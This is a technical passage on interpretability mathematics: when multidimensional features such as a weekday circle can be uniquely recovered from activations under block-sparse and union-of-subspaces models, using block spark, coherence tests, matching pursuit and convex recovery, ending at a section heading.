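# Uniqueness and recovery of multidimensional features in block-sparse and union-of-subspaces models

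## Multidimensional features and what it means to recover one

An activation is the vector that one layer of a neural network produces for a given input. A language model reads text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and each of its layers produces one activation per token. An activation with n numbers is a point in R^n, the layer's activation space. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, want to write each activation as a sum of a few meaningful parts, called features. To trust such a decomposition, they need to know whether the activations determine it, because a different set of parts might fit the same activations equally well.

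In much of this work, a feature is a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, describes each feature as a fixed vector and says that an input containing the feature adds a multiple of that vector to the activation. This allows a space to hold more features than it has dimensions, which the study calls superposition. In the toy networks, the feature directions formed regular shapes such as the pentagon, which fits five features in a plane. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and measuring one feature by projecting onto its direction also picks up about a third of its neighbour's strength. This interference is manageable only when few features are active at once. Having more features than neurons also makes single neurons hard to interpret because, as *Towards a mathematical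 theory of superposition* (2026) points out, features cannot each have their own neuron, and neurons end up responding to several.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Some features do not fit on a line. Take two perpendicular unit vectors u and v in R^n, number the days from j = 0 for Monday to j = 6 for Sunday, and let day j add to the activation the vector

cos(2πj/7) u + sin(2πj/7) v.

| Day | Along u | Along v |
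|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The seven vectors lie in a plane but not on a single line. The coordinate along u does not identify the day by itself, because Wednesday and Saturday both have the value −0.22, but the two coordinates together do. They also place Sunday next to Monday, which positions on a line could not do while keeping the other neighbours in order. These numbers are idealised, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week in circular order inside the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

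Any two unrelated directions span a plane, so a definition of a multidimensional feature has to exclude accidental pairs. Engels and colleagues define a b-dimensional feature as a function from some set of inputs into R^b, active on exactly those inputs. They call it irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be reducible because they are independent, and a code that gives every dog breed its own axis might be reducible because the axes are never active together.

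A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they add to one another and scale with intensity. Earlier writing on linear representation had conflated the two. A circular feature, such as one for the days of the week, conflicts with the first claim but is compatible with the second. Each point on the circle fixes a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray changes how strongly the feature is present without changing which day it represents. There are infinitely many such rays and none is privileged, so treating each as a separate feature would give an infinite list. Olah suggests continuity as evidence that a feature is truly multidimensional. For example, one would want "midnight on Tuesday" to lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

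### Blocks and unions of subspaces

The general model has G subspaces V_1, …, V_G of R^n, each of dimension b. An activation uses k of them:

x = sum of x_g over g in S, with x_g in V_g and S a set of k indices.

The vector x_g is the contribution of subspace g. Engels and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this form, with many more features than dimensions and every pair of subspaces close to perpendicular. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from sums of points on curved surfaces (manifolds) and then assume that each manifold sits inside a b-dimensional linear subspace. This restricts which manifolds the model allows, because a manifold can need a subspace with more dimensions than it has itself. The weekday circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs a two-dimensional subspace, and a more contorted curve could need fifty. Fel and colleagues present the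 model as a hypothesis about activations and do not claim that real activations satisfy it exactly.

To compute with subspaces, one chooses vectors inside them. A dictionary is a matrix D whose columns, called atoms, combine linearly to represent x. A block D_g is a group of b atoms that are active or inactive together, and its span is V_g. Then x = Dz, where the coefficient vector z is split into pieces z_1, …, z_G and block g contributes D_g z_g. A representation is block-sparse when few of these pieces are nonzero, regardless of how many nonzero coefficients they contain. Elhamifar and Vidal (2011), in *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization*, give an example with 100 blocks of unequal size in which the two active blocks contain 200 of the 298 coefficients, so the vector is very block-sparse even though most of its coefficients are nonzero. Conversely, if every block is large, a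 vector with one nonzero coefficient in each block is sparse but not block-sparse.

The same model can be described without atoms, as a union of subspaces, which is the set of all vectors that lie in at least one subspace of a given list. In *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Eldar and Mishali (2008) form the list by taking every sum of k of the original subspaces, which gives "G choose k" members, or 161,700 for G = 100 and k = 3. The union is not a subspace, because adding vectors from two different members usually gives a vector that lies in neither, so ordinary linear algebra is not enough to recover x. Eldar and Mishali show that, after choosing a basis for each V_g, finding x in the union becomes the problem of finding a block-sparse z.

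### How subspaces can overlap

Uniqueness depends on how the subspaces are arranged relative to one another, and two conditions are easy to confuse. Subspaces are disjoint if every two of them meet only at zero. They are independent if the dimension of their sum equals the sum of their dimensions. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) illustrate the difference in *Sparse Subspace Clustering* with three lines through the origin of a plane. Any two of the lines meet only at zero, so the lines are disjoint. They are not independent, because they span only two dimensions while their dimensions add up to three.

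The difference matters as soon as two subspaces can be active at once. Consider the lines spanned by a = (1, 0), b' = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1). A nonzero vector on one of these lines lies on no other, so when k = 1 the vector determines the active line. When k = 2, the vector (2, 1) could come from any of the three pairs of lines, because it equals 2a + b', a + c and 2c − b'.

This ambiguity could not arise if all G subspaces were independent, but G independent subspaces of dimension b require Gb ≤ n, which superposition violates. Small groups of subspaces can still be independent. Fel and colleagues note that k subspaces active together can be independent only if kb ≤ n, a much weaker condition when k is small. Independence within each active group is still not enough, because every two of the three lines are independent and the active pair remains ambiguous.

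Disjoint subspaces can still come close to sharing a direction, and principal angles measure how close. The first principal angle between V and W is the smallest angle between a nonzero vector of V and a nonzero vector of W. The second is the smallest such angle when each vector must also be perpendicular to the vector from its own subspace that attained the first angle, and so on up to b angles. In R^4, with standard axes e1 to e4, let V be the plane spanned by e1 and e2, and let W be the plane spanned by cos α e1 + sin α e3 and cos β e2 + sin β e4, with 0 ≤ α ≤ β ≤ 90°. The principal angles are α and β. If α = 0, both planes contain the line along e1, so they are not disjoint, however large β is.

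In general, if the columns of matrices A and B are orthonormal bases of V and W, the cosine of the first principal angle is the largest singular value of A^T B. In the example, A^T B is the diagonal matrix with entries cos α and cos β. Elhamifar and Vidal (2011) call this cosine the subspace coherence. The near-perpendicularity that Engels and colleagues assume is an upper bound on this cosine.

### Four things one may want to recover

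Suppose a text mentions Tuesday, and its activation is the sum of a weekday contribution and a contribution from some other feature. Recovery could mean finding any of four things. The first is which blocks are active. The second is each block's contribution, which for the weekday block is the vector 0.62u + 0.78v. The third is the subspaces themselves, such as the plane of u and v, which has to be inferred from many activations because one activation doesn't determine it. The fourth is the coordinates inside a subspace, here the pair (0.62, 0.78).

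Researchers divide this list differently. Fel and colleagues distinguish "which factors are present" from "where within each factor" the activation lies, and argue that only the first calls for sparsity. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separates finding the active set from finding the subspaces. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active latents that each have one direction. Its encoder handles the first of these two tasks, and its decoder handles the second.

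The contributions determine the active set, since the active blocks are those with nonzero contributions. Recovering the contributions from x and the active set is possible only if the active subspaces are independent, in which case x splits among them in exactly one way. If all three lines in the plane are active, x can be split among them in infinitely many ways.

A block's contribution can also be unique when its coefficients are not. Elhamifar and Vidal allow blocks with more atoms than dimensions, which they call redundant. If the weekday plane has seven atoms, one pointing at each day, the seven vectors sum to zero, so adding the same number to all seven coefficients does not change the contribution. Removing the surplus atoms makes the coefficients unique for the basis that remains, but the choice of basis is still arbitrary.

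### Why coordinates are a separate matter

Let Q be any orthogonal b × b matrix, that is, one with Q^T Q = I. Then

D_g z_g = (D_g Q^T)(Q z_g).

Fel and colleagues write codes and dictionary atoms as rows, so the identity becomes zD = (zQ^T)(QD). The new atoms QD and new coordinates zQ^T produce the same contribution as the originals. The same Q works for every activation, so collecting more activations does not help distinguish the two sets of atoms.

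On the weekday circle, take Q to be a rotation by one seventh of a turn. Monday's coordinates become (0.62, 0.78), which were Tuesday's, Tuesday's become Wednesday's, and Sunday's become (1, 0). The activations don't change, and the days keep their order and spacing, but Sunday now has the highest first coordinate instead of Monday. Fel and colleagues conclude that, with orthonormal atoms, a sparsity penalty that respects the feature can depend on z_g only through its length. A penalty on separate coordinates would favour some bases over others for reasons unrelated to the feature.

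Rotations are only part of the freedom. For any invertible matrix M,

D_g z_g = (D_g M)(M^(-1) z_g),

and M may stretch and shear. Replace the atoms u and v by u and u + v. Tuesday's coordinates become (−0.16, 0.78) and Wednesday's (−1.20, 0.97), with lengths 0.80 and 1.54, although both contributions still have length 1 in R^n. A plot of the coordinates would show an ellipse. The freedom shrinks to rotations and reflections only if one requires orthonormal atoms in each block. In that case D_g^T D_g = I and (D_g M)^T (D_g M) = I, which together give M^T M = I. For a plane, the requirement cuts four free numbers down to one angle and a possible flip.

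When the dictionary is unknown, the order of the blocks is also arbitrary. Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, prove that under suitable conditions, two dictionaries that explain the same block-sparse data differ only by a reordering of the blocks and an invertible matrix within each block. Such dictionaries are called block-equivalent. Singling out one basis within a block requires other information, such as how the contributions are distributed inside the subspace. Olah's note leaves open whether a feature manifold has a privileged basis at all.

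### The case of single atoms

When b = 1, an invertible matrix is just a nonzero number, so the only freedom inside a block is to rescale its atom. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a decomposition essentially unique when every alternative differs from it only by permutation and scaling. An atom's direction is therefore well defined up to sign, unlike an axis inside a plane.

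For a known dictionary, the classical uniqueness condition uses the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. If the spark exceeds 2k, no vector has two different representations with at most k atoms each, because subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2k atoms. The condition is also necessary. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) states a more general result for blocks, which reduces to this one when the block size is one. The pentagon has spark 3, because no two of its directions are parallel and any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so at most one active feature is identifiable there.

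Real activations may resemble the pentagon example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, describes high coherence among feature directions as probably unavoidable in large language models, along with the resulting risk that several sparse combinations from one dictionary give the same activation.

### What is known and what is sought

Recovery problems differ in how much of the model is known in advance. In the easiest, every block is known. In subspace clustering, as Elhamifar and Vidal define it, the bases and the assignment of points to subspaces are both unknown, but each point lies in a single subspace rather than in a sum of several. *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010) addresses a case where even the grouping of atoms into blocks must be learned from the data.

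| Problem | Known | Sought |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse representation | x and all the blocks | Active blocks and their contributions |
| Sampling from a union of subspaces | The subspaces and some linear measurements of x | x itself |
| Subspace clustering | Many points, each in one unknown subspace | The subspaces and which points belong to each |
| Block dictionary learning | Many sums of k contributions, and the block size | The subspaces, hence the dictionary up to block equivalence |
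| Learning the grouping | Many activations | The atoms and which of them belong together |
| Coordinates inside a block | The subspace and the distribution of contributions in it | Axes that mean something, if there are any |
| Features of a trained network | Activations, with G, k and b all unknown | Whether blocks or single directions describe them better, and which ones |

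## When a block-sparse representation is unique, given the blocks

Suppose a researcher already knows every block of a dictionary D, meaning the weekday plane and the subspace of every other feature. Given an activation x, she finds k blocks whose contributions add up to x. Before she interprets those blocks, she needs to know whether a different set of k blocks, or different contributions from the same blocks, could also add up to x.

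### The exact condition

A coefficient vector is k-block-sparse if at most k of its pieces z_1, …, z_G are nonzero. Eldar and Mishali show that every vector has at most one k-block-sparse representation in D if and only if Dg ≠ 0 for every nonzero 2k-block-sparse g.

Suppose some x has two different k-block-sparse representations, x = Dz = Dz'. Then D(z − z') = 0. The difference z − z' is nonzero, and it has at most 2k nonzero pieces because z and z' have at most k each. So if uniqueness fails, D sends some nonzero 2k-block-sparse vector to zero. Conversely, suppose Dg = 0 for such a vector g. Write g = g_1 + g_2, where g_1 and g_2 each have at most k nonzero pieces and are nonzero on different blocks. Then Dg_1 = D(−g_2). Since g_1 and −g_2 share no nonzero blocks and are not both zero, they are two different k-block-sparse representations of the same vector.

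The same condition can be stated in terms of subspaces alone. The block spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of blocks whose subspaces contain nonzero contributions, one from each, that sum to zero. If the atoms inside each block are linearly independent, every nonzero piece of g gives a nonzero contribution, so a nonzero vector g with Dg = 0 corresponds to a set of nonzero contributions that cancel. Representations with k blocks are therefore unique exactly when k is less than half the block spark. If the block spark is 2, two subspaces share a line, and even a representation with a single active block may be ambiguous.

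Uniqueness for k blocks thus requires every set of 2k blocks to be independent. In a dictionary with at least 2k blocks, this means 2kb ≤ n, so n must be twice as large as the bound kb ≤ n requires for splitting x among blocks already known to be active. Randomly drawn subspaces meet the independence condition with probability one whenever 2kb ≤ n, because any one set of 2k blocks is dependent only if certain determinants are zero, which has probability zero, and there are only finitely many sets.

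The condition concerns all vectors, so a dictionary can fail it while most vectors remain unambiguous. Take the four lines in R^3 along e1, e2, e3 and e1 + e2 + e3. Any three are independent, but the four together are dependent, so the block spark is 4 and the condition fails for k = 2. The vector (1, 1, 0) is ambiguous because it equals both e1 + e2 and (e1 + e2 + e3) − e3. But almost all vectors that use two of the lines, such as (2, 1, 0), lie in the plane of only one pair.

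### Blocks with surplus atoms

In a redundant block, some nonzero coefficients together contribute zero, so the condition on Dg fails for every k, even when the subspaces are well separated. Elhamifar and Vidal encountered this case in face recognition, where each block holds photographs of one person under varying light. Such images lie close to a subspace of about nine dimensions, but a block in their experiments had up to 32 images.

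Their version of the condition is weaker. It applies to a reduced dictionary, which keeps only enough atoms from each block to form a basis of that block's subspace. The active blocks and their contributions are unique if and only if this reduced dictionary maps no nonzero 2k-block-sparse vector to zero. The choice of atoms does not matter, because the block spark depends only on the subspaces.

The proof above still works if we subtract contributions block by block instead of subtracting coefficients. The coefficients can still differ, as they do in the weekday plane with seven atoms.

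### Three planes in R^4

A small dictionary shows what the block structure adds. It has three blocks of two atoms each:

- D_1 = {e1, e2}
- D_2 = {e3, e4}
- D_3 = {e1 + e3, e2 + e4}

We first ignore the blocks and treat the six atoms separately. No two are parallel, but e1, e3 and e1 + e3 are linearly dependent, so the ordinary spark is 3. This guarantees uniqueness only for representations with fewer than 3/2 nonzero coefficients, which means at most one.

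With the blocks restored, a vector in the third plane has the form (p, q, p, q). It lies in the first or second plane only if p = q = 0, so any two planes meet only at zero and the block spark is at least 3. It is exactly 3 because the contributions e1, e3 and −(e1 + e3), one from each plane, sum to zero. The largest number that guarantees uniqueness is again one, but it now counts blocks, so one whole plane may be active with two arbitrary coefficients.

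If any two coefficients may be nonzero, the vector e1 + e3 has two representations: the sum of the atoms e1 and e3, or the atom e1 + e3 alone. Allowing only one active block leaves only the second, because the first uses two planes.

With two active planes, the ambiguity is complete. Write x as (p, q), where p and q are now pairs of numbers. Then x is the sum of

- (p, 0) and (0, q), from the first and second planes;
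- (p − q, 0) and (q, q), from the first and third;
- (0, q − p) and (p, p), from the second and third.

These are the three lines in a plane from the earlier example, with each coordinate replaced by a pair of coordinates. Every vector in R^4 has all three decompositions.

The ordinary spark also depends on the arbitrary choice of basis within each subspace. In this example, if we rotate the basis of the second plane by 30 degrees and the basis of the third by 60 degrees, the subspaces don't change, but the smallest dependent set now contains five atoms. The ordinary condition then guarantees uniqueness for any representation with at most two nonzero coefficients. The block spark is still 3 because it depends only on the subspaces.

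### Tests based on coherence

Checking the exact condition directly means computing the rank of every set of 2k blocks. For G = 100 and k = 3, there are about 1.19 billion such sets, whereas tests based on coherence require checking only pairs.

Eldar and colleagues scale every atom to length 1 and define two quantities. The block coherence compares different blocks:

μ_B = (1/b) × the largest singular value of D_g^T D_h, maximised over pairs g ≠ h.

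The sub-coherence ν is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of the same block. It is zero if every block is orthonormal, and by convention when b = 1. Their condition is

(2k − 1) b μ_B < 1 − (b − 1) ν.

For b = 1, the block test becomes the classical test (2k − 1) μ < 1, where μ is the largest absolute inner product between any two distinct atoms. Ignoring the block structure and treating the kb coefficients in k blocks as unrelated would require (2kb − 1) μ < 1. Since μ_B and ν are at most μ, a dictionary that passes this test also passes the block test, but a dictionary that passes the block test often fails this one.

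The sub-coherence term penalises a choice of coordinates. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, remove it by replacing each block with an orthonormal basis of its subspace, which leaves the number of active blocks unchanged. For orthonormal blocks b μ_B equals the mutual subspace coherence μ_S, the cosine of the smallest principal angle between any two of the subspaces, and the test becomes

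(2k − 1) μ_S < 1.

In general, μ_S is at most b μ_B / (1 − (b − 1)ν), so any dictionary that passes the first test also passes the second.

To show that the second test implies uniqueness, suppose m nonzero contributions, from m different blocks, sum to zero, and let s be the longest. The others sum to −s, so their inner products with s add up to −‖s‖². Each of those inner products is at most μ_S ‖s‖² in absolute value, so (m − 1) μ_S ≥ 1. The block spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ_S, and requiring 2k to be smaller than this gives the test.

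Because μ_S depends only on the worst pair of blocks, one highly coherent pair can make the condition fail for a large dictionary. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore also define the cumulative subspace coherence ζ_k, the largest possible sum of the subspace coherences between one block and k others. Their condition is ζ_k + ζ_(k−1) < 1, with ζ_0 = 0. Since ζ_k never exceeds k μ_S, every dictionary that satisfies the mutual coherence condition also satisfies this one.

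Suppose the planes of a dictionary come in pairs, with coherence 0.4 within each pair and 0 between pairs. All the planes are independent, so any number of them can be active without ambiguity. The mutual test guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1, because at k = 2 it gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which exceeds 1. The cumulative coherence ζ_k stays at 0.4 as k grows, so the cumulative test gives at most 0.8 and guarantees uniqueness for every k. However, ζ_k generally takes more computation than the mutual coherence.

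### Finding the blocks one at a time

Knowing that a representation is unique does not say how to find it. Block orthogonal matching pursuit, the greedy method of Eldar and colleagues, builds up the active set as follows:

1. Set the residual r equal to x, with no blocks chosen.
2. Compute ‖D_g^T r‖ for every block and choose the block with the largest value. For orthonormal blocks this is the length of the projection of r onto the subspace.
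3. Fit x by least squares, using all the blocks chosen so far.
4. Let r be what the fit leaves over. Stop if it is zero, and otherwise return to step 2.

The coherence condition guarantees that every choice in step 2 is correct. Suppose the residual is a combination of the k truly active blocks, with coefficient pieces w_g, and let L be the length of the longest piece, say in block 1. The matrix D_1^T D_1 has ones on its diagonal and entries of size at most ν elsewhere, so it shrinks a vector by a factor of no less than 1 − (b − 1)ν. The other k − 1 active blocks can cancel at most (k − 1) b μ_B L of the result. Hence

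‖D_1^T r‖ ≥ (1 − (b − 1)ν) L − (k − 1) b μ_B L.

For an inactive block h, all k terms are interference, and ‖D_h^T r‖ ≤ k b μ_B L. The earlier lower bound for an active block exceeds this upper bound exactly when (2k − 1) b μ_B < 1 − (b − 1)ν. The method then picks an active block, and the new residual is again a combination of active blocks. Least squares makes that residual perpendicular to every block already chosen, so the method never picks a block twice and finishes within k steps.

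The method can succeed or fail on the three planes. Dividing the atoms of the third plane by √2 gives them length 1. Let x = (3, 1, 3, 1), which lies in the third plane. Its projections onto the three planes have lengths 3.16, 3.16 and 4.47, so the method chooses the third plane and fits x exactly. Now let x = (2, 0, 1, 0), built from 2e1 in the first plane and e3 in the second. The projections have lengths 2, 1 and 2.12, so the method again starts with the third plane, even though x was not built from it. It then reaches an exact fit by adding one of the other two planes. Any algorithm can only guess which two planes x was built from, since x has three two-plane decompositions.

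For orthonormal blocks there is a cheaper variant, block matching pursuit. It skips the least-squares fit and subtracts from r only its projection onto the newly chosen subspace. It may need to revisit blocks, but under the same condition it always picks an active one, and each step multiplies the squared length of the residual by at most

1 − (1 − (k − 1) μ_S)/k.

With k = 3 and μ_S = 0.1 the factor is 0.73, so ten steps leave less than 5% of the original squared length.

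### Finding the blocks by convex optimisation

One could instead look for the z with the fewest nonzero pieces among all solutions of x = Dz. Under the uniqueness condition this recovers the right answer, but the search runs over all sets of blocks, and Elhamifar and Vidal note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Eldar and Mishali replace the count of nonzero pieces with the sum of their lengths:

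minimise ‖z_1‖ + … + ‖z_G‖ subject to Dz = x.

This is the mixed l2/l1 programme. It measures each block by its Euclidean length (the l2 norm), which favours no axis within the block. It then minimises the sum of these lengths (an l1 norm across blocks), which tends to set whole blocks to zero. To solve it, we introduce a number t_g for each block, require t_g ≥ ‖z_g‖, and minimise the sum of the t_g. This is a second-order cone programme, a type of convex problem that standard software handles. The active blocks are those with t_g > 0 in the solution.

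The same coherence condition suffices here, for a different reason. Let S be the true active set and z the true coefficients, and let z' be any other solution of Dz' = x. The pseudo-inverse of the active blocks, D_S^†, turns x back into the true coefficients z_S. Applied to the rival representation, it gives

z_S = sum of D_S^† D_h z'_h over all blocks h.

A block inside S contributes its own piece z'_h to this sum, at its original length. For a block outside S, Eldar and colleagues show that the pieces of D_S^† D_h z'_h have total length at most

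k b μ_B / (1 − (b − 1)ν − (k − 1) b μ_B)

times ‖z'_h‖, and the coherence condition makes this factor smaller than 1. Since the active blocks are independent, z' must use at least one block outside S. So the true representation has a strictly smaller total length than any rival, including rivals with many more active blocks.

When a block has surplus atoms, many coefficient vectors give the same contribution, so the lengths of the coefficient pieces are no longer a natural quantity to minimise. Elhamifar and Vidal also study a programme that minimises the total length of the contributions, ‖D_1 z_1‖ + … + ‖D_G z_G‖. The test (2k − 1) μ_S < 1 applies unchanged to this programme, whether or not blocks have surplus atoms. The two programmes coincide when every block is orthonormal.

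They compared penalising coefficients with penalising contributions on 40 random four-dimensional subspaces of R^100, with 20,000 trials at each number of active blocks. Penalising contributions gave smaller errors at every number of active blocks. When the blocks had no surplus atoms, the coefficient version degraded markedly beyond three active blocks, while the contribution version stayed accurate with more. On photographs of 38 people, with only nine training images each, the contribution version recognised 5 to 10% more faces.

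Eldar and colleagues compared block methods with their atom-by-atom counterparts on two random dictionaries, one with 400 atoms in 40 dimensions and one with 160 atoms in 80. The block methods recovered the coefficients far more often. Making the blocks orthonormal first helped slightly, and with orthonormal blocks the greedy method clearly outperformed the convex one. Both methods have the same guarantee, so it does not predict which will work better in practice.

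### The block restricted isometry constant

Coherence examines pairs of blocks, whereas the block restricted isometry constant examines larger sets. Eldar and Mishali define δ_m as the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_m) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_m) ‖z‖²

holds for every m-block-sparse z. A small constant means that D nearly preserves the length of such vectors. If δ_2k < 1, no nonzero 2k-block-sparse vector can go to zero, and the representation is unique. If δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, the l2/l1 programme finds it.

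Their example is a 4 × 6 dictionary with three blocks of two unit-length atoms. Two atoms from different blocks have an inner product of −0.866, so the ordinary constant for two nonzero coefficients is 0.866. Two atoms from the same block have an inner product of at most 0.289 in absolute value, so δ_1 = 0.289. The ordinary property fails for four nonzero coefficients because the dictionary contains four linearly dependent atoms, but those atoms come from three different blocks. If the four coefficients must fill two blocks, the lower inequality holds with a constant of 0.966. This constant is far above 0.414, but it is enough to make a single active block unique.

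The constant also controls what happens when x is not exactly a sum of k contributions, which is the realistic case for activations. Suppose x = Dz + noise, with noise of length at most ε, and replace the constraint Dz = x with ‖x − Dz‖ ≤ ε. Eldar and Mishali bound the error in the recovered coefficients by

C_0 R/√k + C_1 ε,

where R is the total length of the pieces of z outside its k largest. Both constants depend on δ_2k alone. For δ_2k = 0.2 they are about 3.1 and 8.5, and they grow without limit as δ_2k approaches 0.414.

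Computing restricted isometry constants such as δ_2k is NP-hard in general, so for a given dictionary one usually uses coherence instead. With orthonormal blocks, δ_2k is at most (2k − 1) μ_S.

### The tests on the three planes

Dividing the atoms of the third plane by √2 makes all three blocks orthonormal, so ν = 0. The first two planes are perpendicular. D_1^T D_3 and D_2^T D_3 both equal the identity matrix divided by √2, so μ_S = 0.707 and μ_B = 0.354. When the third block is paired with either of the others, ‖Dz‖² ranges from 0.293 to 1.707 times ‖z‖², so δ_2 = 0.707.

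| Test | Value | Must be below | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coherence, one coefficient | 0.707 | 1 | passes |
| Ordinary coherence, two coefficients | 2.121 | 1 | fails |
| Block coherence, one plane | 0.707 | 1 | passes |
| Mutual subspace coherence, one plane | 0.707 | 1 | passes |
| Cumulative subspace coherence, one plane | 0.707 | 1 | passes |
| Block restricted isometry, one plane | 0.707 | 0.414 | fails |
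| Mutual subspace coherence, two planes | 2.121 | 1 | fails |

Of the two failures among the block tests, only the one with two active planes reflects real ambiguity. With one active plane, the representation is unique and both algorithms recover it, even though the isometry test fails. All these tests are sufficient conditions, so a dictionary that fails one may still have unique representations.

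### Two bases and an uncertainty relation

Some dictionaries have enough structure to permit a better bound. Take two orthonormal bases of the whole space, and divide each into n/b blocks. Suppose a nonzero x needs A blocks of the first basis and B blocks of the second. The block uncertainty relation of Eldar and colleagues is

(A + B)/2 ≥ √(AB) ≥ 1/(b μ_B),

where μ_B compares blocks of the first basis with blocks of the second. A vector therefore cannot be concentrated on few blocks in both bases if the bases are incoherent.

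To see why, let x have length 1 and expand its inner product with itself, writing one copy in the first basis and the other in the second. Each term is at most b μ_B times the product of the lengths of two pieces, one from each basis. The squared lengths of the A pieces sum to 1, so their lengths sum to at most √A. Likewise, the lengths of the B pieces sum to at most √B. Hence 1 ≤ b μ_B √(AB).

Joining the two bases gives one dictionary with 2n/b blocks. If nonzero contributions from its blocks sum to zero, those from the first basis form some nonzero vector x and those from the second form −x, so at least 2/(b μ_B) blocks take part. The block spark is therefore at least 2/(b μ_B) = 2/μ_S, whereas the general argument gave only 1 + 1/μ_S.

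The joined dictionary can attain this bound. For n = 32 and b = 2, one example joins the standard basis to a complex basis formed by multiplying each entry of the 16 × 16 Fourier matrix by the 2 × 2 identity. Each Fourier entry has magnitude 1/4, so μ_S = 1/4 and the block spark is at least 8. A vector with the same nonzero pair in every fourth block, and zeros elsewhere, uses four blocks in each basis, so the block spark is exactly 8. A representation with up to three active blocks is therefore unique, while uniqueness can fail with four. The general coherence test guarantees uniqueness only up to two blocks. Even two blocks contain four coefficients, twice as many as ordinary coherence covers in this dictionary.

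### How many nearly perpendicular subspaces fit

A dictionary for superposition has many more blocks than n/b, and then μ_S cannot be arbitrarily small. Let P_g be the n × n matrix that projects onto V_g. Its trace is b. Add up all the projectors, and call the sum T. The trace of T is Gb, which is also the sum of its n eigenvalues. For a given sum, the squares of n numbers add up to the least when the numbers are equal, so

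trace(T²) ≥ (Gb)²/n.

On the other hand, T² consists of the G terms P_g², each with trace b, and the G(G − 1) products P_g P_h. The trace of P_g P_h is the sum of the squared cosines of the b principal angles between the two subspaces, which is at most b μ_S². So

trace(T²) ≤ Gb + G(G − 1) b μ_S².

Combining the two inequalities gives the packing limit:

μ_S² ≥ (Gb/n − 1)/(G − 1).

For three planes in R^4, μ_S is at least 0.5. The dictionary above has μ_S = 0.707, so an arrangement with a lower μ_S is possible. But three planes in R^4 are always linearly dependent, so no arrangement guarantees that a representation with two active planes is unique.

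For a large dictionary, the right-hand side approaches b/n, so μ_S cannot fall much below √(b/n). The coherence test can then guarantee uniqueness for at most about √(n/b)/2 active blocks, while dimension counting allows up to n/(2b). The table compares these limits for G = 10,000 blocks in a space of n = 768 dimensions.

| b | Smallest possible μ_S | Largest k the coherence test can cover | Coefficients in those blocks | Largest k that is unique for random blocks |
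|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 14 | 14 | 384 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 10 | 20 | 192 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 7 | 28 | 96 |
| 8 | 0.102 | 5 | 40 | 48 |
| 16 | 0.144 | 3 | 48 | 24 |

The third column shows the best case, since it assumes a perfect arrangement of the subspaces, which may not exist. Larger blocks allow more coefficients in total but fewer active features. For planes, no dictionary of this size can pass the mutual test with more than ten active blocks, although random planes have unique representations with up to 192.

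The experiment with 40 subspaces of R^100 has the same gap on a smaller scale. There μ_S is at least 0.124, so the mutual test can guarantee uniqueness for at most four active blocks, while random subspaces of that kind give unique representations with up to twelve. A dictionary that fails the test at k = 5 may therefore still give unique representations, and proving that it doesn't requires finding 2k or fewer contributions that cancel.

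Even when representations are unique, high coherence can make identifying the active block sensitive to small errors. Suppose two planes meet only at zero, but their first principal angle is one degree. A representation with one active block is unique, but a vector of length 1 in the first plane can be about 0.017 from a vector of length 1 in the second. An error of that size in the activation can therefore change which block appears to be active.

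## How many linear measurements determine a signal in a union of subspaces

So far the researcher has had the whole activation x. Suppose instead that she keeps only y = Φx, where Φ is a fixed M × n matrix, so that she has M linear combinations of the n entries of each activation. She knows the list of subspaces and wants to know how large M must be for y to determine x.

The problem of the previous section is a special case, with the coefficient vector z as the signal and D as the map. The k-block-sparse vectors z form a union of coordinate subspaces, and k-block-sparse representations are unique exactly when D maps no two of these vectors to the same x. The general theory allows any list of subspaces U_1, …, U_L of any dimensions.

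### The pairwise-sum condition

A map is injective on a set if it sends different members of the set to different outputs. Testing this on a union of subspaces is awkward because the difference of two members usually lies outside the union. However, the difference of a vector in U_i and a vector in U_j always lies in the subspace U_i + U_j. Lu and Do (2008) use this fact in *Sampling Signals from a Union of Subspaces* to show that a linear map Φ is injective on the union if and only if it is injective on every sum U_i + U_j.

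If Φ is injective on every sum U_i + U_j, then it is injective on the union, because any x_1 in U_i and x_2 in U_j with the same image both lie in U_i + U_j and must therefore be equal. Conversely, suppose Φ is not injective on some U_i + U_j. Then Φ sends a nonzero vector u + v to zero, with u in U_i and v in U_j. Hence Φu = Φ(−v), so u and −v are different members of the union with the same image.

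To distinguish every pair of signals in the union, a linear map into R^M must be injective on each sum U_i + U_j. This requires M to be at least d_max, the largest dimension of any such sum. d_max can exceed the number of parameters that describe a signal. Lu and Do give the example of a function with K polynomial pieces, each with r coefficients, that join at unknown breakpoints. A function with three cubic pieces has 14 parameters, made up of 12 coefficients and two breakpoints. But the difference of two such functions can have five cubic pieces, and therefore 20 coefficients, so at least 20 linear measurements are needed.

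### Why almost any map with that many measurements works

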